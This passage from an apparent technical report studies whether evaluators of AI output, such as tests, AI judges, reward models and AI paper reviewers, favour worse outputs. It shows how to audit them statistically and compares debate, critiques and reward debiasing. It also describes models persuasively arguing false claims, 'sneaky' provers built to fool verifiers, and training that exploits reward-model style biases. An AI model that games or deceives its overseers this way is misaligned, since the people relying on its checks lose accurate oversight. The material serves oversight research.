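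Voters therefore favored a model that its developer had tuned to win votes. This would show inversion only if the model's answers were also worse than those of the models it beat. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick*, a page by a research group that tracks AI models, ranks the released version 15th of the 101 models on its benchmark index at the time, well below second place. But the two versions behaved differently, so the released version's rank doesn't prove that voters overrated the other one. A fair test would give both versions the same questions with known answers and compare their accuracy with the votes they receive.

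The episode shows a practical problem with choosing a model by its public ranking. The ranking applies only to the version people voted on, and a developer can release a different version under nearly the same name.

### Automated tests and code maintainers

Developers often use automated tests to decide whether an AI-written patch (a proposed code change) is good enough. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, has compared these tests with human review in two studies.

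METR's *Research Update* (2025) used 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the patches without seeing the tests, and 38% of its attempts passed. METR's researchers then reviewed 15 patches by hand, and none was ready to merge, meaning to become part of the project's code. The table gives the share of patches with each fault:

| Fault | Failed the tests (11 patches) | Passed the tests (4 patches) |
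|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Missing or poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing problems | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

Whether the tests were a good gate depends on what counts as a correct patch. If a correct patch only needs a working main function, three patches were correct and all three passed the tests, as did one of the 12 faulty patches. That makes T 100% and F about 8%, although the sample is tiny. If a correct patch has to be ready to merge, none of the 15 qualified, so T can't be calculated.

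Patches that passed the tests had about as many documentation and readability faults as patches that failed, which is unsurprising because the tests were not designed to check for either. The faults still mattered, since METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a test-passing patch ready to merge. The original maintainers took 1.3 hours on average to do the whole task.

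#### What maintainers would merge

In a larger study, METR (2026) had four maintainers of three open-source projects review 296 AI-written patches for 95 issues in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems with automated tests. The patches came from five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR did not tell the maintainers whether a person or an AI had written each patch.

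The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that their projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR adjusted for this by dividing the acceptance rates for AI patches by 68%, so a rate of 34% would become 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

The tests had a high rate of false accepts by the maintainers' standard, but most of the patches they rejected were invalid. Of the 296 AI patches, 265 had passed the tests, and the published averages imply that maintainers accepted a little under 40% of these before any adjustment. METR also had the maintainers review the 31 patches that had failed, which covered 27 issues, and they found valid patches for only one of those issues.

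These figures allow a rough estimate of J, with the maintainers' decisions as the ground truth. About 56% of all the models' patches passed the tests. If 38% of the passing patches and 4% of the failing ones were acceptable, T was about 93% and F about 45%, which gives a J of nearly 0.5. The 4% figure is uncertain because it comes from so few issues. But even if 19% of failing patches were acceptable, the upper end of a 95% interval, J would still be about 0.2, so the tests were not inverted, though they were lenient.

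The maintainers rejected some patches for not fixing the problem or for breaking other code, and rejected others that worked but were too long or did not follow the project's standards. A company that only needs working code would therefore count fewer false accepts than METR did. But METR told the maintainers to ignore whether a patch came with its own tests, which made their review easier to pass than usual.

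Test suites can also reject good patches. OpenAI has noted that tests taken from real code changes can be too strict because they check for one particular solution. A suite that rejects any correct program is no longer guaranteed against inversion. People had already screened SWE-bench Verified for overly strict tests, so the low rate of wrongful rejections METR found there may not hold for test suites in general.

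The results also don't show how well current agents would do. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the newest model in the study, and each model had only one attempt, without the feedback a human developer would normally get. METR attributes the result partly to the single attempt without feedback and does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches.

The gap between the test pass rate and maintainers' acceptance rate may have widened as models improved. The adjusted acceptance rate rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the pass rate. Among models that were the best available at release, the difference was 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, so it could easily be due to chance.

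### AI reviewers of scientific papers

Conferences have begun using AI reviewers to cope with the growing number of papers. The AAAI conference on artificial intelligence used AI reviewers alongside human ones for all 22,977 submissions to its 2026 main track.

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 separate criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and related journals. They judged whether each criticism was correct, how significant it was, and whether the reviewer had supported it with enough evidence. They also picked the best and worst human reviewer of each paper. The AI reviewers could read each paper's files and code and search the web.

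| Reviewer | Correct criticisms | Average significance of correct criticisms (0 to 2) | Correct, highly significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 50.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 36.2% |

The AI reviewers made more mistakes than the best human reviewer, but their correct criticisms were more important on average. Each AI reviewer could make at most five criticisms of a paper, while the human reviewers had no limit. Kim and colleagues consider the limit a stricter standard for the AI reviewers, but it may also have helped them by making them leave out their weaker points.

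This study can't show whether AI reviewers favor worse papers. The scientists rated criticisms, not decisions to accept or reject, and a reviewer could make sound criticisms but still recommend the wrong papers. Every paper in the sample had also eventually been published.

Kim and colleagues found that the AI reviewers often exaggerated minor problems, which could make them reject good papers. The reviewers also lacked knowledge of the methods of particular subfields and lost track of details in long papers, so they might miss serious errors.

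Adding more AI reviewers may not help much with this. When researchers compared pairs of criticisms from different reviewers, both criticisms made the same point about the same part of a paper in about 21% of pairs from AI reviewers and about 3% of pairs from human reviewers. Agreeing on a real problem is not a fault, but reviewers who notice the same things may also miss the same problems.

#### Cautious writing

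*When AI reviews science* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested two AI reviewers on papers submitted to ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference. The reviewers penalized cautious writing, favored papers from prestigious institutions, and gave way when authors replied confidently without evidence.

A bias against caution could lead a reviewer to prefer worse papers if their authors tend to overstate their results. If good and bad papers are written with equal confidence, the bias only makes the reviewer's verdicts less reliable.

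### Rejected outputs and disputed standards

Most evidence from gates in use starts with an accepted output that went wrong. People use accepted outputs, so they notice their faults, but they seldom go back to check what a gate rejected.

*Who Finishes the Job?* (Barnett, 2026) followed 6,774 patches that AI coding agents wrote and open-source projects merged, and 5,044 human patches from the same projects and period. The odds that a patch later needed a fix were 1.62 times as high for the AI patches as for the human ones.

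This difference doesn't mean that the projects' reviewers were worse at judging AI patches. For any gate, the odds that an accepted output is wrong equal the odds before review multiplied by F/T. If the reviewers had the same T and F for both kinds of patch, the 1.62 would reflect a difference that existed before review. A strict, lenient or inverted gate could produce the same figure. To tell which kind of gate the projects had, researchers would also have to examine the rejected patches.

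Those decisions can be hard to assess afterwards. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Vanderose, 2026) examined patches that maintainers had labeled as low-quality AI work. Projects rarely merged them and typically closed them within three days, usually without giving a reason. The reasons maintainers did give ranged from concrete failures, such as code that would not build, to an impression that the patch looked like AI. Some of the rejected patches may have been good. If so, the maintainers' true-accept rate was lower than it should have been, and a study of merged patches would not detect this.

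Disagreement about what counts as a good output makes measurement harder still. The maintainers in METR's study rejected 32% of the human-written patches that their own projects had merged. Kim and colleagues cite a similar result from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, which had two committees independently review about 10% of its submissions in 2014 and again in 2021. Each time, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

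Random mistakes by the people who later judge the outputs move the gate's measured J closer to zero but don't change its sign, as long as their judgments are better than chance. Biases are more dangerous because they can change the sign. If the gate favors polished writing and the judge does too, the judge will approve polished errors, which can make an inverted gate look useful. A judge who dislikes outputs that seem AI-written can make a useful gate look inverted, if the gate tends to accept outputs in that style. METR reduced the second risk by hiding the source of each patch, but maintainers may still have recognized some by their style.

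## How to measure whether a given gate is inverted

Accepted outputs alone can't show whether a gate is inverted. Suppose an organization's gate accepts 400 of 1,000 outputs, and a check finds that 340 of the 400 (85%) are correct. Whether that is a good result depends on the 600 outputs that nobody checked:

| | If 80% of all outputs are correct | If 90% of all outputs are correct |
|---|---|---|
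| Accepted | 340 correct, 60 wrong | 340 correct, 60 wrong |
| Rejected | 460 correct, 140 wrong | 560 correct, 40 wrong |
| True-accept rate (T) | 42.5% | 37.8% |
| False-accept rate (F) | 30.0% | 60.0% |
| J | +0.125 | −0.22 |

In the second case, the organization would have done better to use a random output.

### The audit step by step

1. Decide what counts as a correct output. Record the version of the gate, its threshold, and the model whose outputs it reviews.
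2. Save every output as it stood when the gate gave its verdict, including the rejected ones. If the model later revises a rejected answer, keep the original.
3. Draw random samples of about equal size from the accepted and the rejected outputs.
4. Remove the verdicts and scores, shuffle the two samples together, and have a stronger process label each output as correct or wrong.
5. Compare accuracy in the two samples and calculate T, F and J with intervals.
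6. Repeat the comparison within groups chosen in advance, such as hard questions, long answers and confident answers.

A stronger process has something the gate lacked, such as more time, better tools or a reference answer. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) used such a process to test automated verifiers on AI-made spreadsheets and presentations for investment banking. Two practicing bankers independently judged whether the work met each of 2,464 criteria and agreed on 92.1%. A senior reviewer then settled the disagreements and corrected other labels where necessary.

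### From labels to J

Suppose the gate accepts 80% of outputs, and auditors label 200 accepted and 200 rejected ones. They find that 170 of the accepted outputs (85%) and 184 of the rejected ones (92%) are correct. The accuracy gap is −7 points, and because the gap and J have the same sign, this already points to inversion. The 95% interval is

(a − r) ± 1.96 × √(a(1 − a)/n_a + r(1 − r)/n_r),

where a and r are accuracy among accepted and rejected outputs, and n_a and n_r are the sample sizes. Here the interval runs from about −13 to −1 points, so it just excludes zero.

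The size of J also depends on the overall acceptance rate A, which the logs provide:

T = Aa / (Aa + (1 − A)r)

F = A(1 − a) / (A(1 − a) + (1 − A)(1 − r))

These give T = 79%, F = 88% and J = −0.10. Calculating T and F directly from the 400 labels would instead give J = −0.17, because rejected outputs make up half of the sample but only a fifth of the outputs the gate reviews.

The interval formula assumes independent outputs. If the sample contains several answers to the same question, auditors should resample whole questions instead, as Dücker and colleagues did with whole tasks. An interval entirely below zero indicates inversion, and one entirely above zero rules it out for the outputs sampled. A narrow interval around zero means the gate is close to useless, whatever the sign of J.

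### How many outputs to label

To have an 80% chance of detecting a given difference between T and F at the usual 5% significance level, auditors need about

n = 7.85 × (T(1 − T) + F(1 − F)) / (T − F)²

correct outputs and the same number of wrong ones. The constant is (1.960 + 0.842)², where 1.960 comes from the significance level and 0.842 from the 80% chance of detection.

| T | F | J | Correct outputs needed | Wrong outputs needed |
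|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 32% | −0.07 | 650 | 650 |
| 45% | 55% | −0.10 | 390 | 390 |
| 40% | 60% | −0.20 | 95 | 95 |
| 93% | 51% | +0.42 | 15 | 15 |

For the first row, the calculation is 7.85 × (0.1875 + 0.2176) / 0.0049, or about 649. That row is close to the 513-question exam result. The exam data included only 96 right initial answers, so the test had less than a one-in-three chance of detecting a difference of this size. The last row resembles the AI judges that Iyengar tested on MATH-500. Ruling out inversion for a reasonably good gate takes only a small sample, although the formula is rough at that size.

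The same formula works for samples drawn by verdict, with a and r in place of T and F. Detecting the 7-point gap in the earlier example with 80% power would take about 325 accepted and 325 rejected outputs.

Auditors have to label more outputs when errors are rare. If correct outputs are plentiful, about 48 wrong ones are enough to distinguish a 40% acceptance rate from a 60% one. But if only 2% of outputs are wrong, auditors would have to label about 2,400 to find 48 errors. Sampling equally from accepted and rejected outputs would not reduce that number much.

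#### Difficulty, length and confidence

Each group needs a large enough sample of its own. The 25 engineering questions in the exam results from Sedoc and colleagues, for example, are far too few to detect even a 20-point difference. Testing many groups also produces false alarms. If a gate's J is zero in all eight groups tested, there is still a 34% chance that at least one will show a significant difference. Dividing the 5% significance level by eight fixes this, but distinguishing 40% from 60% then requires about 155 outputs of each kind in every group, instead of 95.

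Auditors can measure a question's difficulty by how often the model answers it correctly in a separate set of attempts. Length is best compared among answers to the same question, because hard questions often need longer answers.

### Wrong answer keys

The labels that come with a benchmark may be wrong. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, re-examined all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. They approved 668 without changes, corrected 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. One computer-science question was about how often a method for speeding up text generation accepts a draft when the same model writes and checks it. The answer key gave "less than 100% of the time", on the grounds that chips' calculations differ slightly, but in theory the method always accepts the draft.

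The errors matter most when an audit sorts questions by difficulty. After Zhai and colleagues corrected the text or answers of flawed questions, GPT-5.2's accuracy on those questions rose from 14% to 52%. Its accuracy on the whole text-only exam rose from 33% to 43%. The flawed questions had looked unusually hard, so sorting by difficulty would put them in the hardest group, where theory also predicts conditional inversion.

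If the gate's verdict depends only on whether an output is truly correct, bad labels change J in a simple way:

measured J = true J × (u − v),

where u is the share of outputs labeled correct that really are correct, and v is the share of outputs labeled wrong that are in fact correct. Suppose the key marks 40 of 400 answers to hard questions as correct. If 24 of those 40 really are correct, and so are 80 of the 360 marked wrong, then u is 0.60 and v is 0.22. A gate with a true J of 0.40 would appear to have a J of only 0.15. The sign changes only if v exceeds u, which could happen in a small group full of flawed questions.

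Re-checking only the answers where the gate and the key disagree favors the gate, because every correction would move a label toward the gate's verdict. Auditors should also re-check a random sample of the answers where they agree. Zhai and colleagues had outside experts review each question, had several models attempt it eight times to flag suspicious keys, and left the decision to a second group of experts. For labels that remain disputed, auditors can calculate J twice, once with every dispute settled in the gate's favor and once with all of them settled against it.

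### Labelers who share the gate's weaknesses

The formula for measured J fails if the labelers and the gate tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose a gate accepts 40 of 100 correct outputs and 60 of 100 wrong ones, so J is −0.20. If the 60 false accepts are well written, labelers might mistake half of them for correct. They would then label 130 outputs correct, of which the gate accepted 70 (54%), and 70 wrong, of which it accepted 30 (43%). Measured J would be +0.11.

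More labelers of the same kind would not solve this. Letting labelers run the code or open the sources helps more, as does reducing every output to plain text first. Auditors can also mix in polished outputs they know are wrong and count how many the labelers miss.

Existing label sets can have a similar flaw. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) built simple predictors that used only the surface form of the outputs, such as their length. On five public label sets, these predictors reproduced 55–67% of the labels. In RewardBench, the shorter answer was the preferred one in 59.7% of pairs, because an attempt to remove length bias had reversed it. A gate can score well or badly on such a set because of the style it favors. In a constructed set, a link between length and correctness may only reflect how someone built the set, whereas in a random sample of real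 outputs it is part of what you are measuring.

### Scores that can hide inversion

Suppose 90% of outputs are correct, and a gate accepts 94% of the correct outputs and 97% of the wrong ones. Its J is −0.03, even though it agrees with the true labels 85% of the time. Its F1 score, which combines the accuracy of the accepted outputs with the share of correct outputs accepted, is also high, at 0.92.

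Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) show in *Reliability without Validity* that raw agreement with people can overstate how well an AI judge performs. They tested 21 judges in about 541,000 judgments. On MT-Bench, a set of answer pairs with human preferences, judges that agreed with people about 85% of the time had a Cohen's kappa of only about 0.48. Chance agreement, the paper's explanation, accounts for only part of this gap. If the three labels (first answer, second answer or tie) were equally common, correcting 85% for chance would give (0.85 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or 0.78. Much of the remaining difference probably arises because the 85% leaves out pairs that people called ties.

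Kappa is still safer than raw agreement for detecting inversion, because for yes-or-no verdicts it is negative exactly when J is negative. All 21 judges had a kappa of at least 0.27 on JudgeBench, which is evidence against overall inversion there.

Repeatability is even weaker evidence that a gate works. When Norman and colleagues ran Qwen 3 8B several times on the same pairs, its reliability score was 0.992 out of 1, but it strongly favored answers in one position. They recommend showing each pair in both orders, repeating the test at least three times and using at least two benchmarks. A judge's rank can depend on the benchmark. Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th of the 21 judges on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench.

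F1 has a different problem, which is that it merges over-acceptance with over-rejection. Dücker and colleagues published the error counts for four verifiers on 396 criteria for personal-productivity tasks, such as managing a calendar. All four used Gemini 3 Flash. The F1 scores are theirs, and the other columns follow from their counts:

| Verifier | F1 | T | F | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf | 0.955 | 96% | 6% | 0.90 |
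| AutoRubric | 0.934 | 96% | 10% | 0.86 |
| Archipelago | 0.842 | 50% | 3% | 0.47 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | 0.827 | 81% | 21% | 0.61 |

Archipelago and Agent-as-a-Judge have similar F1 scores, but Archipelago rejects half of the work that meets the criteria, while Agent-as-a-Judge accepts a fifth of the work that doesn't. J ranks the two in the opposite order from F1. F1 here treats unmet criteria as the class to detect, so a verifier that rejected everything would score 0.747 on F1 and zero on J.

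J also determines how well a judge can compare models. Collot and colleagues show that when a judge has the same T and F for two models, the measured difference in their accuracy is the true difference multiplied by J. With a J of 0.47, a 10-point difference shrinks to about 5 points. If J is negative, the less accurate model scores higher.

### Using an AI judge as the labeler

An organization may want to label thousands of outputs with an AI judge and correct for its mistakes. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describe a way to do this, which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. People first label a calibration set, which gives the judge's own T and F. If the judge then marks a share m of new outputs as correct, the estimated true share is

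(m − F) / (T − F).

The denominator is the judge's J, so the estimate is imprecise when the judge is poor. Suppose half the outputs in a pool are correct, the calibration set has 100 correct and 100 wrong outputs, and AI labels are unlimited. With T = 90% and F = 30%, the 95% interval is about ±9 points. With T = 80% and F = 70%, it is about ±60 points, which is too wide to be useful.

The correction remains valid if the base rate changes, but it assumes that the judge's T and F stay the same. A new model can break that assumption, since stronger models make errors that are harder to catch. The assumption can also fail within an audit, because the judge may miss more errors among the outputs that the gate accepted. For features such as length, Lee and colleagues suggest measuring the judge's errors in each group and correcting each group separately. Auditors can do the same for accepted and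 rejected outputs.

The method does not always save human effort. If the judge is equally accurate on correct and wrong outputs, its J must be at least about 0.71 before the corrected estimate can be more precise than one made by applying the same number of human labels directly to the outputs. None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues compared on Chatbot Arena votes was good enough, although GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on an easier benchmark.

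### Natural samples, planted errors and rewrites

| Test material | What it estimates | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of real outputs | T, F and J in actual use | Expensive when errors are rare |
| Planted errors | F for the kinds of error planted | Real errors may be harder to catch |
| Style-matched rewrites | The effect of style or content when the other stays fixed | Doesn't show how often such cases occur |

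Planted errors are useful when real errors are rare, because their labels are known. But they can make a gate look better than it is if they are easier to catch than real errors, as they seemed to be in the deception test by Zhang and colleagues. Planted errors also can't be used to measure T, so auditors should mix them with outputs known to be correct.

Chen and colleagues tested how rewrites affected seven AI judges that checked whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. Some edits changed only the wording, so a good judge should keep its verdict. Others changed the meaning, for example by removing a "may" or extending a finding from one river basin to all of them, and human annotators confirmed that these should change the verdict. When the judges' thresholds were set so that at least 90% of verdicts stayed the same after wording-only edits, the judges changed their verdicts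 after only 32% of the edits that changed the meaning. That rate was 12 points higher for broadened claims than for more strongly worded ones.

These figures show insensitivity rather than inversion. The measure also counts any change of verdict as a success, even one in the wrong direction. To detect inversion, auditors should pair a correct output with an edited version that is wrong and record both verdicts. J for the pairs is the share in which the gate accepts only the correct version minus the share in which it accepts only the wrong one. Pairing can greatly reduce the number of labels needed. If the gate accepts only the correct version in 5% of pairs and only the wrong version in 12%, detecting the 7-point difference takes about 270 pairs, compared with 650 correct and 650 wrong outputs if they are unpaired.

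The best test depends on what the gate does:

- **Release gate.** The decision concerns the outputs users will actually receive, so a random sample from the current model should carry the most weight. Planted errors are a useful addition for rare but serious failures.
- **Selector.** Auditors can take a few hundred questions, generate as many candidates as the real system does, and label both the submitted answer and one picked at random. If the submitted answers are less accurate, the selector is doing harm. Testing with fewer candidates could miss a failure that appears only among the highest scores.
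- **Training reward.** Style-matched rewrites can reveal before training which features the model could exploit. Random samples at several points during training then show whether J is falling. In the analysis by Rad and colleagues, J applies to each prompt separately, so a positive average could hide prompts on which training is making wrong answers more common.

### What to report

An audit report is most useful if it gives the four counts (correct and wrong outputs, accepted and rejected), the overall acceptance rate and how the auditors drew the sample. Readers can then calculate T, F, J and the accuracy gap. The report should also give intervals, the versions of the gate and the model, how often the labelers agreed, how many labels remained in dispute, and the results for every group tested, not only the ones that showed a reversal. The audit should be repeated whenever the model, threshold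 or gate prompt changes.

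## Comparative tests of gate designs

An audit can reveal an inverted gate, but it doesn't supply a better one. Researchers have tested several designs against plainer gates. A fair comparison has to count both the wrong outputs a gate accepts and the correct ones it rejects, because any gate can accept fewer wrong outputs by rejecting more of everything. A design is better if F falls by more than T does, which raises J.

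### Removing style from the score

If a reward model favors long or confident answers, developers can correct its scores without retraining it. The simplest correction subtracts a small penalty for every character. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, compared this penalty with two other methods. One uses locally weighted regression to estimate how much of each score comes from length, then subtracts that part. The other, their own, finds neurons whose activity tracks length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text or wording that repeats the question. It holds these neurons, fewer than 2% of the total, at their median values while the model scores an answer.

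The table gives accuracy on RM-Bench, whose hard pairs give the wrong answer the more attractive style:

| Reward model | Correction | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM (2B) | None | 86.7% | 71.5% | 45.7% | 68.0% |
| GRM (2B) | Length penalty | 84.0% | 71.6% | 51.3% | 68.9% |
| GRM (2B) | Regression | 69.5% | 70.2% | 67.0% | 68.9% |
| GRM (2B) | Neurons | 86.2% | 71.9% | 47.6% | 68.6% |
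| FsfairX (7B) | None | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| FsfairX (7B) | Length penalty | 82.4% | 77.1% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
| FsfairX (7B) | Regression | 59.6% | 74.1% | 80.1% | 71.3% |
| FsfairX (7B) | Neurons | 89.0% | 75.7% | 49.0% | 71.2% |

Regression raised FsfairX's hard score by 30 points and lowered its easy score by 29, so overall accuracy stayed the same. Regression had replaced a preference for long answers with a preference for short ones, but a developer who looked only at the hard pairs would have called it a success. The neuron method avoided this trade-off but changed scores little, and it slightly lowered FsfairX's hard score. The plain length penalty did at least as well overall as either alternative.

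Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, edit only the last step of a reward model, which turns the model's internal representation h of an answer into a score, w · h + b. An encoder first learns to detect seven attributes, including length, formatting, confidence and sycophancy. It learns from natural differences between answers and, for most attributes, from rewrites that deliberately add or remove the attribute. For each attribute, the method finds the direction C in which h tends to move as the attribute increases, and replaces w with

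w − λ × (w · C / C · C) × C.

At λ = 1, moving h along C no longer changes the score. The researchers chose the λ that changed scores most while keeping the loss of accuracy on ordinary preference pairs within a set limit. For a new set of answers, BiasReducer picks the attributes that most influence the scores, without knowing which answers are better.

Averaged over five reward models, accuracy on RM-Bench's hard pairs was:

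| Version | Chat | Code | Math | Safety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 26.1% | 32.4% | 40.9% | 84.7% | 52.5% |
| Further training on augmented preference data | 33.3% | 35.7% | 46.1% | 87.3% | 56.8% |
| BiasReducer | 44.8% | 43.7% | 48.0% | 89.8% | 60.8% |

BiasReducer beat the version with further training in every subject. Outside safety, though, the edited models still preferred the wrong answer in more than half of the hard pairs, so the conditional inversion weakened but didn't disappear.

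The method's largest gain, from 32.8% to 50.8%, came on 1,000 pairs of chatbot answers in which people had preferred the shorter one. The other answer was at least 30% longer and at least as heavily formatted. A gate that always chose the shorter answer would score 100% on this set, so a higher score here, as on the hard pairs, could mean either that the gate is fairer or that it has become biased toward short answers. The limit on lost accuracy gives some protection against such a bias.

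Liu and colleagues also trained two small language models with an edited and an unedited reward model. With the edited reward model, Qwen3-4B's answers averaged 285 words instead of 331, and Claude Sonnet 5 rated their quality 4.53 out of 10 instead of 4.29. Llama-3.2-3B's quality rating hardly changed, but its answers became less wordy and less sycophantic. The ratings cover general quality, so they don't measure whether the models' errors became easier or harder to catch.

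### Debate, critiques and legible solutions

Other designs give reviewers more information without trying to change how they judge it. A single persuasive adviser is a poor source of that information. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports experiments in which language models were as persuasive when arguing for false claims as for true ones, as long as the listener was unsure. False claims did relatively worse only with people who were already confident of the truth. Confidence was a weak safeguard, because 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

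#### Early results from 2024

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested whether giving an adviser an opponent would help a judge. Two language models read a science-fiction story and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge could not read the story, but a tool marked which of the debaters' quotations were genuine. In the comparison condition, a single adviser argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time.

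| Judge | No help | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Since the adviser was right half the time, these accuracies correspond to a J of 0.56 for people and 0.08 for language models. Selecting the most persuasive arguments from many samples helped advisers who defended wrong answers more than those who defended right ones, and it made the judge less accurate. In debates, selecting for persuasion had the opposite effect. An opponent therefore seemed to protect against the kind of optimization that can make a gate favor worse outputs.

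These results are now mainly of historical interest, and later work qualified them. The judges could not see the story, so debate may have helped mostly by supplying quotations. When Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested tasks such as mathematics and coding, where the judge could see the whole problem, debate's advantage over a single adviser shrank.

The single-adviser baseline is also disputed, because the researchers made the adviser defend an answer it might not have chosen. *Confirmation bias* (2025) instead uses "open" consultancy, in which the adviser argues for its own answer.

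#### Later tests with people

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 before and after help from either a debate or a single adviser. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with a single adviser. It fell most, from 65.5% to 52.6%, when the adviser disagreed with people who held mainstream beliefs.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that human judges' scores rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% with a single adviser. The percentages suggest samples of only about 92 and 80 judgments, and the debate group started lower. Chance could explain the difference between the two final scores. As the title indicates, weaker AI judges did not benefit from debate.

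#### When a critic helps an AI judge

The clearest evidence on false accepts comes from Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. One model wrote and defended a solution, and a critic, free to agree or disagree, argued its own view. A weaker judge, who could see the problem and the solution, then decided whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition there was no critic. The gains below are in macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for correct and wrong solutions:

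| Task | Solver and critic | Judge | Gain from adding a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 |
| Visual logic puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Visual logic puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |

In the three pairings that improved, F fell by 7.3 to 10.0 points and the share of correct solutions rejected stayed about the same, so J rose by about as much as F fell. The critic had given the judge something concrete to check, such as an input on which the program failed.

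In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. After reading the critic, the judge also did much less checking of its own and relied on the critic's opinion. Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when the critic is the better classifier and the judge verifies what the critic says. This remains a hypothesis because there were only five pairings, and the models that benefited were also the more capable ones.

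The rebuttals made no measurable difference. A single critique provided most of the benefit with less work, which fits earlier findings with human reviewers. McAleese and colleagues (2024) found that model-written critiques helped people spot flaws in model-written code, although the critics sometimes invented problems. Invented problems can lower T, so a test of critiques must include correct outputs.

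A much longer debate produced a larger gain. *VeRA* (2026) compared a single GPT-5.2 judge with a debate system on 195 candidate answers to 58 problems. The published counts imply that 58 of the answers were correct and 137 wrong, which gives these averages over three runs:

| Gate | Correct answers accepted (T) | Wrong answers accepted (F) | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| One GPT-5.2 judge | 52% | 18% | 0.34 |
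| Debate | 64% | 2% | 0.62 |

Debate improved both rates, but it used up to 25 model calls per answer instead of one, so the improvement could have come from the arguing, the extra computation, or both. The system still rejected more than a third of the correct answers. Some were too hard to check, and the agents raised mistaken mathematical objections to others.

A correct verdict can also rest on a mistaken reason. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) points out that most tests of debate and critique score only the verdict, not whether the judge found the real error. A judge that rejects a wrong proof because of an imaginary flaw gets full credit, but the same habit could make it reject correct proofs. The paper's datasets record what is wrong with each flawed solution, so researchers can score the reason too.

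#### Training for legible solutions

Kirchner and colleagues (2024) changed the solutions instead of the reviewer. They trained one model to write solutions that a small verifier could evaluate, and a "sneaky" model to write convincing but wrong solutions, which they used to train the verifier to resist deception. People with limited time also found the resulting solutions easier to check. The method addresses a problem that Wen and colleagues saw after RLHF, when evaluators missed errors in tangled programs. But rewarding readable reasoning does not guarantee a true conclusion, and the benefit could shrink on harder problems.

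### Splitting a claim into small checks

Critiques still require the reviewer to weigh arguments. Zhang and colleagues analyze a review in which only passed checks count, so a fluent explanation alone does not help a claim get accepted. The reviewer requests details from the model and checks them, accepting the claim once enough checks have passed and rejecting it if any check fails.

Their guarantees depend on three numbers for each check:

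- q, the largest chance that a wrong claim passes when the reviewer performs the check correctly;
- c, the smallest chance that the reviewer performs it correctly;
- a, the smallest chance that an honest model supplies adequate details.

In the worst case, a wrong claim passes whenever the reviewer makes a mistake. It therefore passes one check with probability at most 1 − c(1 − q). If the three numbers are the same for all n checks,

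F ≤ (1 − c(1 − q))^n and T ≥ (a × c)^n.

The main example is the claim that a matrix M is the product of two other matrices, A and B. A full check multiplies A by B and compares the result with M. A smaller check, known as Freivalds' test, picks a random list r of zeros and ones and compares A(Br) with Mr, which takes far less arithmetic. A wrong product passes this test at most half the time. Both reviews have the same total effort to spend:

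| Review | q | c | F is at most | T is at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One full multiplication | 0 | 0.938 | 0.062 | 0.938 |
| Five random checks | 0.5 | 0.992 | 0.033 | 0.911 |

The full check is perfect in principle, but the reviewer is more likely to make a mistake while doing it. Compared with the full check, five small checks nearly halve the limit on false accepts and lower the guaranteed true-accept rate by 2.7 points. The guaranteed J hardly changes (0.876 for the full check and 0.879 for the small ones). Splitting the work therefore helps mainly when accepting a wrong claim is worse than rejecting a right one.

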